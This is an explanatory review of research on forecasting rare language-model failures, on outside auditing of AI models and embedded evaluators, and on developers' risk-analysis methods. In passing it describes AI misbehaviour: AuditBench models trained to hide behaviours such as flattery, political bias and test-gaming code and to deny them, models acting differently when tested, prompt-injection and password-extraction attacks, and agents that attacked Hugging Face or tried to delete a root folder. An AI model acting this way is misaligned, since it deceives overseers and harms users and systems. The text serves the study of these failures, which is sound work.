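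Inputs less risky than the worst one also matter, because their risks add up. If a million inputs each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also used the fitted line to forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 questions.

The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion questions would mean scoring a billion questions. The test and deployment questions also came from the same source. Real attackers revise the questions that fail, so the questions that matter most may be unlike anything in the test.

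Later evidence for this kind of forecast has a similar weakness. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests, each worded in 25 ways, and used a random 30 per cent of the 7,725 versions to forecast the worst risk in the rest, which stood in for deployment. The forecasts were reliable. But with 25 versions of each request, a random split almost always puts some wording of every request in both groups, so the test gives little evidence about requests that nobody had thought of. The deployment group was also only about twice the size of the test group.

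### Why the line can miss

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real users' prompts that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, making each forecast from 44 prompts and repeating it 200 times.

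For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where a model's forecasts were worst, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not generally more predictable. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

This result is a serious problem for anyone relying on the method to usually err on the safe side, although 44 prompts is a very small test and an offensive first word is a mild failure. The direction of the bias also varies. With larger test sets, forecasts of other WildChat measures, such as reply length, were mostly too high. For a similar offensive-word score on the smallest Qwen model, forecasts were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts but too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the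 bias by multiplying the forecast by a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error as follows, leaving aside a remainder that is small for some kinds of curve:

forecast − outcome = noise + curvature − effect of a missing kind of input

The noise comes from luck in the test sample. The highest score among 1,000 inputs might belong to a one-in-300 input or a one-in-5,000 input, and the tester can't know which. This noise is present even if the true curve is perfectly straight. It makes the forecast somewhat too high on average when the tester fits a line to ten scores in the usual way.

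Curvature means the scores bend away from the line as inputs get rarer. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster. The amount of curvature varies between models and measures of risk, which helps explain why the same method can err in both directions.

The hardest failures to forecast are those caused by a kind of input missing from the test. Suppose one message in 100,000 to the railway chatbot contains a pasted email with hidden instructions for the model. A test of 1,000 messages has a 99 per cent chance of including no such message, while ten million messages would include about 100. If the test included none, the line would describe only ordinary messages, however well it fitted them. More sophisticated statistics wouldn't help if ordinary messages carried no information about how the chatbot handles those with hidden instructions.

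### Training a model to fail predictably

If the shape of the curve depends on the model, a developer can try to change the model to make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum take a large set of inputs and repeatedly split it at random into a small test group and a large deployment group. They forecast the deployment group's highest scores from the test group, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

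A model could also become more predictable by becoming worse. In training without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk. It also penalises changes to the model's normal behaviour.

Researchers tested this in two artificial settings, each with a rare and dangerous kind of input that a small test set would usually lack. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts were optimised attacks. Training the model to make its failures easier to forecast reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training it only to keep the secret. In the second, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping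 on traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as when the agent was trained only to perform better. The unsquared errors fell by factors of roughly 8 and 4.

The password result is less useful than it looks because both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a developer with a model that safe would hardly need the forecast. Squeezing all the scores closer together also reduces the forecast's error without making the curve any straighter. In a later experiment with harder prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum corrected for this squeezing and found that their main method had made the forecast worse. They consider the correction a diagnostic rather than the proper measure, since a forecast that improves through squeezing is still more accurate.

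After training with the main method on the real toxic prompts, the models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, so the researchers don't count those runs as evidence for the method. A version that limits how far the scores can move reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models trained with it gave normal answers to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts. That reduction roughly halves the error on a log scale, so a forecast that was too low by a factor of 100 might become too low by a factor of 10.

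The remedy assumes that the developer can retrain the model and has a score that measures the right thing. If the score covers only the first word of a reply, for example, retraining might lower it while the model still leaks the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this by sampling longer replies and found no leaks after training. The training also requires scoring a deployment-sized set of inputs, so it saves effort only if the developer needs many more forecasts afterwards.

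Most importantly, the training inputs must include the rare kind of input that causes the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and grids, but only with the kinds of attack and trap they had used in training. A developer who has never seen an email with hidden instructions can't train a chatbot to handle it predictably.

### Has safety training worked?

Developers also need to know how often a model fails when people give it the same input many times. Reichherzer and colleagues studied this in October 2026, using models fine-tuned to make a failure rarer. In their main example, Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens. A plain comparison can reveal information through its timing, so the safe code is designed to take the same time whatever the tokens are. In 2,000 attempts, both the original and the fine-tuned model typically made no mistakes, so the test couldn't show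 whether the fine-tuning had helped. Finding out by counting mistakes took a few hundred thousand attempts.

Their method, ALE, makes the failure common, measures it there and works backwards:

1. Calculate how the fine-tuning changed the log-probability of each possible next word, then push the model in the opposite direction by an amount α. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and higher values should give models that fail more often.
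2. Find a setting α* at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line. The researchers estimate this from how far the model's replies have drifted from the original's, so nobody has to judge the replies at this stage.
3. Generate 1,024 replies at α* and count the share that fail, P*. The word probabilities in the failing replies also give the slope of the line, s.
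4. Estimate the failure rate at any other setting β as P* × e<sup>(β − α*)s</sup>.

In the token example, 124 of the 1,024 replies (12.1 per cent) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.121 × e<sup>−5.5 × 1.6</sup>, or about 2 in 100,000.

The researchers compared 41 such estimates with direct counts of failures as rare as a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. The worst estimate was too low by a factor of about eight. This overall accuracy is impressive for about a thousand judged replies per batch, although the method also needs many unjudged replies, which take less work to collect. The direct counts had to contain at least five failures, so the comparison can't show how well ALE works for failures too rare to count directly, where developers would need it most.

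All the evidence comes from one fairly small model writing short code in response to fixed prompts. The method also needs the word probabilities of both the original and the fine-tuned model, which a developer has but an outsider with black-box access usually doesn't. It estimates the rate for a particular prompt, so it can't show how many users will send that prompt. ALE could perhaps estimate the failure probabilities that Jones and colleagues' method needs for each input.

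Deliberately making failures common is harmless when the failure is a few lines of bad code that nobody runs. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

### Someone has to define the failure

All of these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. Jones and colleagues had to specify a harmful sentence or a key word, and Schwarzer and Niekum a password or a list of offensive words. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, but again for a specific harmful output.

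An accurate estimate of a failure rate can be of little use if the failure is poorly defined. In one of the coding tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if its code passed the functional tests but failed a security test. For two versions of the model, every failure in the direct count was code that loaded the file safely but mishandled an error. A developer with a good estimate of that rate would still have known little about how often the model wrote code that an attacker could exploit.

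These methods therefore forecast how often or how severely a model will fail in a known way. They can also give some idea of what triggers the failure, since the highest-scoring inputs show what nearly causes it. But before the discovery of emergent misalignment, a developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code could have forecast how often it would write insecure code, and would have had no reason to score its opinions about enslaving humans.

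The automated audit that Williams and colleagues use looks for unlisted kinds of failure, but only among the sampled conversations, so both approaches can miss a failure that is rare and unlisted. Even the rule of three can't bound the rate of such a failure, because nobody would have counted it if it had occurred in the test.

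## Controlled tests of what access and tools add

An outsider who wants to predict a model's failures usually has less data than its developer and can see less of the model. Researchers can measure how much this matters by giving the same investigator different data or tools and keeping everything else the same, but few have done so. Two useful examples are OpenAI's comparison of different data and a comparison of different tools by a team mostly at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. The team trained 56 models to misbehave and had an AI system investigate them.

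### Private and public conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulations used recent ChatGPT conversations, which outsiders can't obtain, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the chats. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the OpenAI team ran the simulation on 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

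The mean factor error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. If someone forecasts that the railway chatbot will invent a refund rule 20 times in every 100,000 conversations, the true figure would be about 11 or 35 if the forecast is off by a factor of 1.75, and about 8 or 49 if it is off by 2.44. An outsider with public data could therefore tell common failures from rare ones, but might not notice that a failure had become twice as common.

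The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and was right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is somewhat useful to a customer who has to choose between chatbots. Simulation with private data had predicted the direction of change correctly 84 per cent of the time, but that figure excludes rates that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

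WildChat differs from the private data in at least two ways: the conversations are older, and they come from people who didn't mind strangers reading them. The study can't separate these effects. A new public collection would remove much of the outsider's disadvantage if age is the main problem, but it would have the same gap if people keep their most revealing requests out of public collections.

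The comparison probably makes outsiders look better placed than they are. OpenAI's staff made both sets of forecasts, and the study was meant to vary only the conversations. A real outsider would also have to imitate ChatGPT's tools and hidden instructions, and even for OpenAI, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. She would need the company's permission to test a model before release. After release, she couldn't check her forecast without the company's logs, which contain the true rate.

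WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may also be a worse guide to other companies' models, and nobody has shown that a similar collection would work for agents. Still, an outsider can test several companies' models on the same public conversations, which no developer can easily do with its private logs.

### Reading the chain of thought

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader in the WildChat forecasts, the mean error for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1.

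The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). But with so few categories of misalignment, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so the result is only weak evidence that the chain of thought doesn't matter.

The benefit of reading a model's hidden reasoning probably depends on the failure. Someone who reads only a reply containing fabricated facts may see that it is false, but can't tell whether the model lied or made a mistake. The hidden reasoning should add much less when the failure is plain in the reply itself. Williams and colleagues also warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. Insiders would then lose some of this advantage.

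### Searching for planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so it is hard to tell what share an investigator has found. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the faults themselves. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when a relevant subject comes up.

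The team made four models for each behaviour. Two learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and the other two learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the assistant had behaved that way. The team then trained every model not to confess. In each pair, one model learned to imitate evasive answers, while the other also learned from confessions marked as bad examples, which made it more secretive.

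The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could talk with the target and change its instructions, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end of each run it listed ten possible hidden behaviours, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The team did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool, or 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
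|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the target write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts, with the start of each reply already written | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used an additional AI model to write varied inputs, and their techniques didn't help without it. When the investigator used the same techniques but wrote its own inputs, it succeeded in 34.5 to 35 per cent of runs, no better than with conversation alone.

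The five white-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in secrecy. The tools made little difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On the more secretive models, the investigator did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

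The 58 per cent figure also depends heavily on how the team made the models. The winning tool found 83 to 87 per cent of the behaviours that targets had learned from documents, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles that training. Real developers don't usually train their models on thousands of documents describing the faults they will later look for. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

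### Why good evidence can go unused

A tool can reveal something true about a model without helping the investigator, and one reason is that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, often didn't use it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried the tool. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway.

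Some tools misled the investigator. Changing the target's internals to make it more honest often made it report faults it didn't have, and the investigator then wasted effort on them. The harm from Petri's transcripts was less obvious. They raised the number of runs that found a habit of deferring to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number that found a strong concern about animal welfare from 60 to 37. Investigators that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions to the target, and half of these investigators used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas. The mechanics with the shortened fault tree made a similar mistake when they blamed the causes they could still see.

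The investigator also had to work out what the evidence meant. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that handled only the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, found some for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. An experienced programmer might have guessed from these what to try next, but Claude Haiku 4.5 asked general questions about puzzles and coding and usually missed the cheating.

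The same tool did help with a target that was biased against regulating AI. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and the success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. However, two of the black-box tools found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. The team had also used this target while developing its tools, so the white-box result may somewhat overstate how well the tool works.

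A more capable investigator might make better use of every tool, and the ranking of the tools could change. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that the need for automated help may shrink as AI agents improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available in 2026, so these results are a poor guide to what the best investigator could do with white-box access.

In a real audit, there may also be nothing to find. *AuditBench* told the investigator that the target had a planted behaviour and allowed it nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer given ten suspected faults in a model that had none would have to check them all. The planted faults came from narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so faults that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find, particularly with white-box tools.

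### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than black-box access. Nobody can try every input, so black-box tests can reveal failures but can't show that there are none. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input make the model more likely to fail, instead of searching by trial and error. She can also train the model a little further to see whether its safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it.

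They give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for bias. With white-box access, she can try to train a classifier to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, she would have stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers this way.

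The best tools in *AuditBench* were all black-box, which counts against Casper and colleagues' claim that white-box audits are more useful for finding problems even in a system the public will use only as a black box. But the study tested only part of what they recommend, because the investigator couldn't fine-tune the target, calculate attacks from its weights or inspect its training data.

Contests with human auditors have given stronger evidence that deep access helps. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, though it may have failed for other reasons. They cite another contest in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

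The disagreement is smaller than the title of Casper's paper suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods compete well with white-box ones on language models, and recommend using both because the two kinds of method find different failures. *AuditBench* also supports their warning about clean results, since even with the best tool the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. A run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

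"Black-box" can also mean more access than the public has. The best tools in *AuditBench* use only the model's inputs and outputs, but they require control over the conversation's format, such as having the model write the user's next message. Companies that sell chatbots don't usually give customers that control.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that such tests are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, because the auditor uses the system itself. That guarantee looks too strong now that models can recognise most conventional tests, since a model may behave differently during an audit than it does with a real user, such as a passenger asking about a refund.

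Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built and uses a model, such as its code, training data and internal test results. Recent user conversations fit this description, and the controlled evidence supports access to them. OpenAI's forecasts were clearly better with private data than with WildChat (p = 0.0001). Recent records of real use may be more useful than access to a model's weights for estimating how often it will fail, though no study has compared the two directly.

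### Embedded evaluators

Developers worry that outsiders with this much access will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggested hosting auditors on the company's premises, much as nuclear facilities admit international inspectors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let *embedded evaluators* work inside their companies, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

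Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made the case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, but evaluators inside OpenAI might still have failed to see the attack coming. Apollo also stands to gain from deeper access, and three of its staff were among Casper's co-authors.

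OpenAI had already tried a small version in July and August, when the non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, and were escorted on site. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

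The right to publish then came into dispute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI replied that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

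Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR staff had been embedded at the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of these agreements.

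| Evaluator and company | What the evaluators can see | Main limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No customer data or privileged legal advice; model architecture only with approval | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses the staff they can talk to and can withhold some information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
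| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, and selected internal tests | OpenAI decides on each further request | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to what the companies promised, but OpenAI's agreements do not. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI's agreement with METR covers misbehaviour in one large training run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for the fourth evaluator, Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

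Access to staff matters because an evaluator can't request a document she has never heard of. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots". She also complains that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. The blogger thezvi quotes another of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

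Anthropic's terms also have a gap. If METR can't see customer data, it may be unable to run its own deployment simulation on recent conversations. It would then lack the only kind of access that has clearly improved forecasts in a controlled test. Anthropic could run the simulation for METR, but METR would have to trust Anthropic's figures.

Some of Anthropic's outside scrutiny is less independent than the rest. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against this sort of commercial tie.

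Evaluators with generous access still have to read what they receive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team of six at Anthropic could easily run into the same problem, which also held back the investigator in *AuditBench*.

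None of these arrangements is a controlled experiment. The evaluators differ in skill, time and subject as well as access, so if METR finds more at Anthropic than Apollo does at OpenAI, nobody will be able to tell whether access was the reason. Transluce, whose staff were due to start in early December, plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That record would at least show which missing information Transluce thought important.

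## Studies of development teams and mixed expertise

Developers decide which failures to look for long before an outside evaluator sees their system. Researchers study how they decide mostly through interviews, surveys and workshops. These studies can show what developers think about and what obstacles they face. They are weaker evidence of how accurately developers anticipate failures, because few compare the failures developers expected with those that later occurred.

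### How developers look for failures

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers were building AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions for a user. They talked mostly about risks that could harm the product. Nineteen worried about inaccuracy, since an agent's early mistake can affect its later steps, and 14 worried about leaks of personal data or company secrets. They thought less about wider effects, such as people losing their jobs.

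Some of what the participants knew came from building agents. Lee and colleagues sorted the participants' main concerns into ten kinds of risk and found that the AI Risk Atlas, an existing catalogue, didn't fully cover three of them: agents breaking their own rules, errors that build up as one component passes its work to the next, and delays that build up the same way. An outsider who worked only from the catalogue could have missed these risks.

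But nine of the 35 said they had little to guide them. Few senior colleagues had built agents, which were still very new, so developers relied on their own judgement and experience with older systems. That experience helps with inaccurate answers, which older chatbots also gave, but less with actions that those chatbots couldn't take. In one case, a cybersecurity team raised the alarm about an agent that was trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all of a computer's other files.

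Some interviewees also foresaw failures but left them unaddressed. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that owned the tool had other priorities. Fifteen of the 35 interviewees said they had limited responsibility for some risks, often because another team had built the part in question, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require. Another developer gave one kind of error a low priority because agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". Helping these teams imagine more failures would do little to solve these problems.

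IBM may be a favourable case because the study included only developers who had already worked on their agents' risks, and the company had an AI ethics board. The researchers also gave the developers a list of risks to rate before the interview, which may have introduced some of them to risks they hadn't considered.

For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that teams often learned of serious fairness problems only when users complained. In 2022 Michael Madaio and colleagues reported that teams had trouble choosing which groups of people to include in their tests, a difficulty that *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) also mentions. For example, a team that tests how well speech recognition works for men and women, but not for people with strong regional accents, won't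 notice if it fails for people with those accents.

Later studies address somewhat different questions, but their findings suggest that these problems remain. According to *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), practitioners define and measure fairness inconsistently, and many projects have no formal way of ensuring it. A team that chooses its groups well can still misjudge fairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal accuracy across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect existing inequalities.

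Companies still learn about failures from user complaints. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a chatbot update after about a week. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), the company noticed the fault because so many users had posted about it.

### Developers' lists and recorded incidents

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks developers write down with the harms that happen. They collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A model card is a page that describes a model and its limitations. Only 14 per cent of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing useful, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged.

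The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Rao and colleagues sorted these into seven categories and did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI.

| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
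| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, such as scams that use faked videos. Academic researchers had paid more attention to this than developers had, and it made up 17 per cent of the risks in a large collection of academic work. Social, economic and environmental harm made up another 18 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of incidents, but Rao and colleagues point out that slow, widespread harms are less likely to make the news.

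These figures are shares of attention, so they don't measure how many failures developers anticipated. A developer who lists ten risks, one of them malicious use, has anticipated malicious use even though it is only a tenth of the list. Developers also copy from each other, and 96 per cent of the cards' risk sections were exact duplicates. The comparison counts every copy, so the developers' column partly measures which texts were copied most. The study is good evidence that developers as a group write little about misuse, but weaker evidence that a particular team would fail to think of it.

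*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real test by matching each incident to the company that made or used the system. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that could matter to them. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after. In 852 of these (45 per cent), the company had already disclosed that type of risk. The rate was highest for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, at 67 per cent. It was 2 per cent for broad social harms, such as damage to the news media.

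Engineers may have thought of a risk that is missing from these filings, since companies write them for investors and can leave out harms that don't cost the company money. The matches may also overstate what the companies foresaw. Two people checked 94 of them and agreed that 89 described the harm that occurred, but almost half of those 89 relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which would be too vague to help an engineer much.

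The result also depends on how finely one divides the risks. With 24 types, half of the incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor soon afterwards. The share falls to 42 per cent with seven broad categories, and to 26 per cent if any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure. Companies hadn't disclosed the type beforehand in 1,049 cases, and they disclosed it soon afterwards in only 99 of these.

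A better test of designers' foresight would compare a team's list of predicted failures with the system's later failures. The hospital study of two antibiotics came close to this, but the incidents it used happened before the teams met.

### Two structured methods

Failure mode and effects analysis, the hospital teams' method, goes through a system part by part or step by step. The team scores every failure it lists, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number*. Suppose the railway company lets its chatbot issue refunds. Part of the analysis might look like this:

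| Part | How it can fail | Effect | Severity × frequency × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Mistakes a question about refunds for a request | Cancels a ticket that the passenger needs | 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 |
| Fare database | Contains last year's rules | Pays refunds that the company doesn't owe | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 |
| Payment tool | Pays but reports an error | Chatbot tries again and pays twice | 5 × 2 × 8 = 80 |

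A single wrong score can change the ranking. If the payment fault should have scored 4 for frequency instead of 2, its number doubles to 160 and it moves from last to first. The hospital teams' frequency scores bore little relation to their incident records, so the list is probably more useful than its order.

*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts with the losses that the company wants to avoid, such as paying money it doesn't owe or leaving a passenger without a valid ticket. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Here, a manager sets the chatbot's refund limit, and the chatbot instructs the payment tool. The team then asks how each instruction could be unsafe, and finally what could cause this. For the instruction "pay a refund", it would consider four possibilities:

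| How the instruction can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't give it when it should | The train didn't run, but the passenger gets nothing |
| The chatbot gives it when it shouldn't | The passenger has already used the ticket |
| The timing or order is wrong | The passenger gets the money before the ticket becomes invalid |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A family gets a refund for one of its four tickets |

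In the third case, every component may be working as its designer intended. The payment tool pays refunds at once, but the ticket system cancels tickets only every hour, so a passenger who notices can travel free before the ticket is cancelled. A team that asked only how each part could break might easily miss this. STPA is therefore a partial answer to Perrow's worry about unexpected interactions. STPA also covers people, so if the manager raises the refund limit to reduce complaints but never receives reports of fraud, the diagram will show that those reports are missing.

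The lists can become very long. A system with ten such instructions has 40 combinations of instruction and type. If each could be safe or unsafe depending on five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the train was late, there are 40 × 32 = 1,280 cases to consider. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes this growth as a major limitation and suggests that language models could help write the entries. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA also leaves out likelihood. It can help a team anticipate the kind of failure and its trigger, but not how often the failure will happen.

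There is little evidence on how well either method predicts the failures of machine-learning systems. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about their first reactions to both. The practitioners thought the methods could add useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports six analyses of the development of image generators, three with each method. One researcher led all of them, so the results may depend as much on that person's skill as on the method.

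Comparing the number of hazards can also be misleading. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with its extended version and reports that ordinary STPA finds only some of the hazards. The extended version takes longer and includes more of the developers' decisions, so it was almost certain to produce a longer list. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra hazards ever caused harm.

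Two engineers at Google spent five months working part-time to apply STPA, a hazard analysis method, to the reliability of a service. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), they found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". But the incidents had already happened, so hindsight may have helped the engineers find the causes. The claim also doesn't cover how many of the hazards they listed never caused trouble.

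### Imagining that it has already failed

A much quicker method is the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has failed, suggests reasons for the failure, and plans how to prevent them. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025) describes it as a management strategy. The team treats the failure as past because people often find it easier to explain something that has happened than something that might happen.

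Advocates of premortems often say that this kind of thinking improves people's ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) says that it helps people identify them "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) has almost the same passage without "correctly", and cites a 1989 study by Mitchell and colleagues. In that study, people gave reasons for hypothetical events, which had no true causes to check the reasons against, so the 30 per cent figure does not measure accuracy. A premortem still takes little effort and may make it easier for a worried engineer to speak up.

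In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tried more elaborate methods in ten workshops with 54 people. Some groups discussed a chatbot companion and others an AI system for allocating donated kidneys. One method was the Futures Wheel, in which a group asks what would happen if the technology became common, and what would follow from that. Another was Empathy Mapping, in which the group describes what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel. Both methods did clearly better than free discussion for the chatbot.

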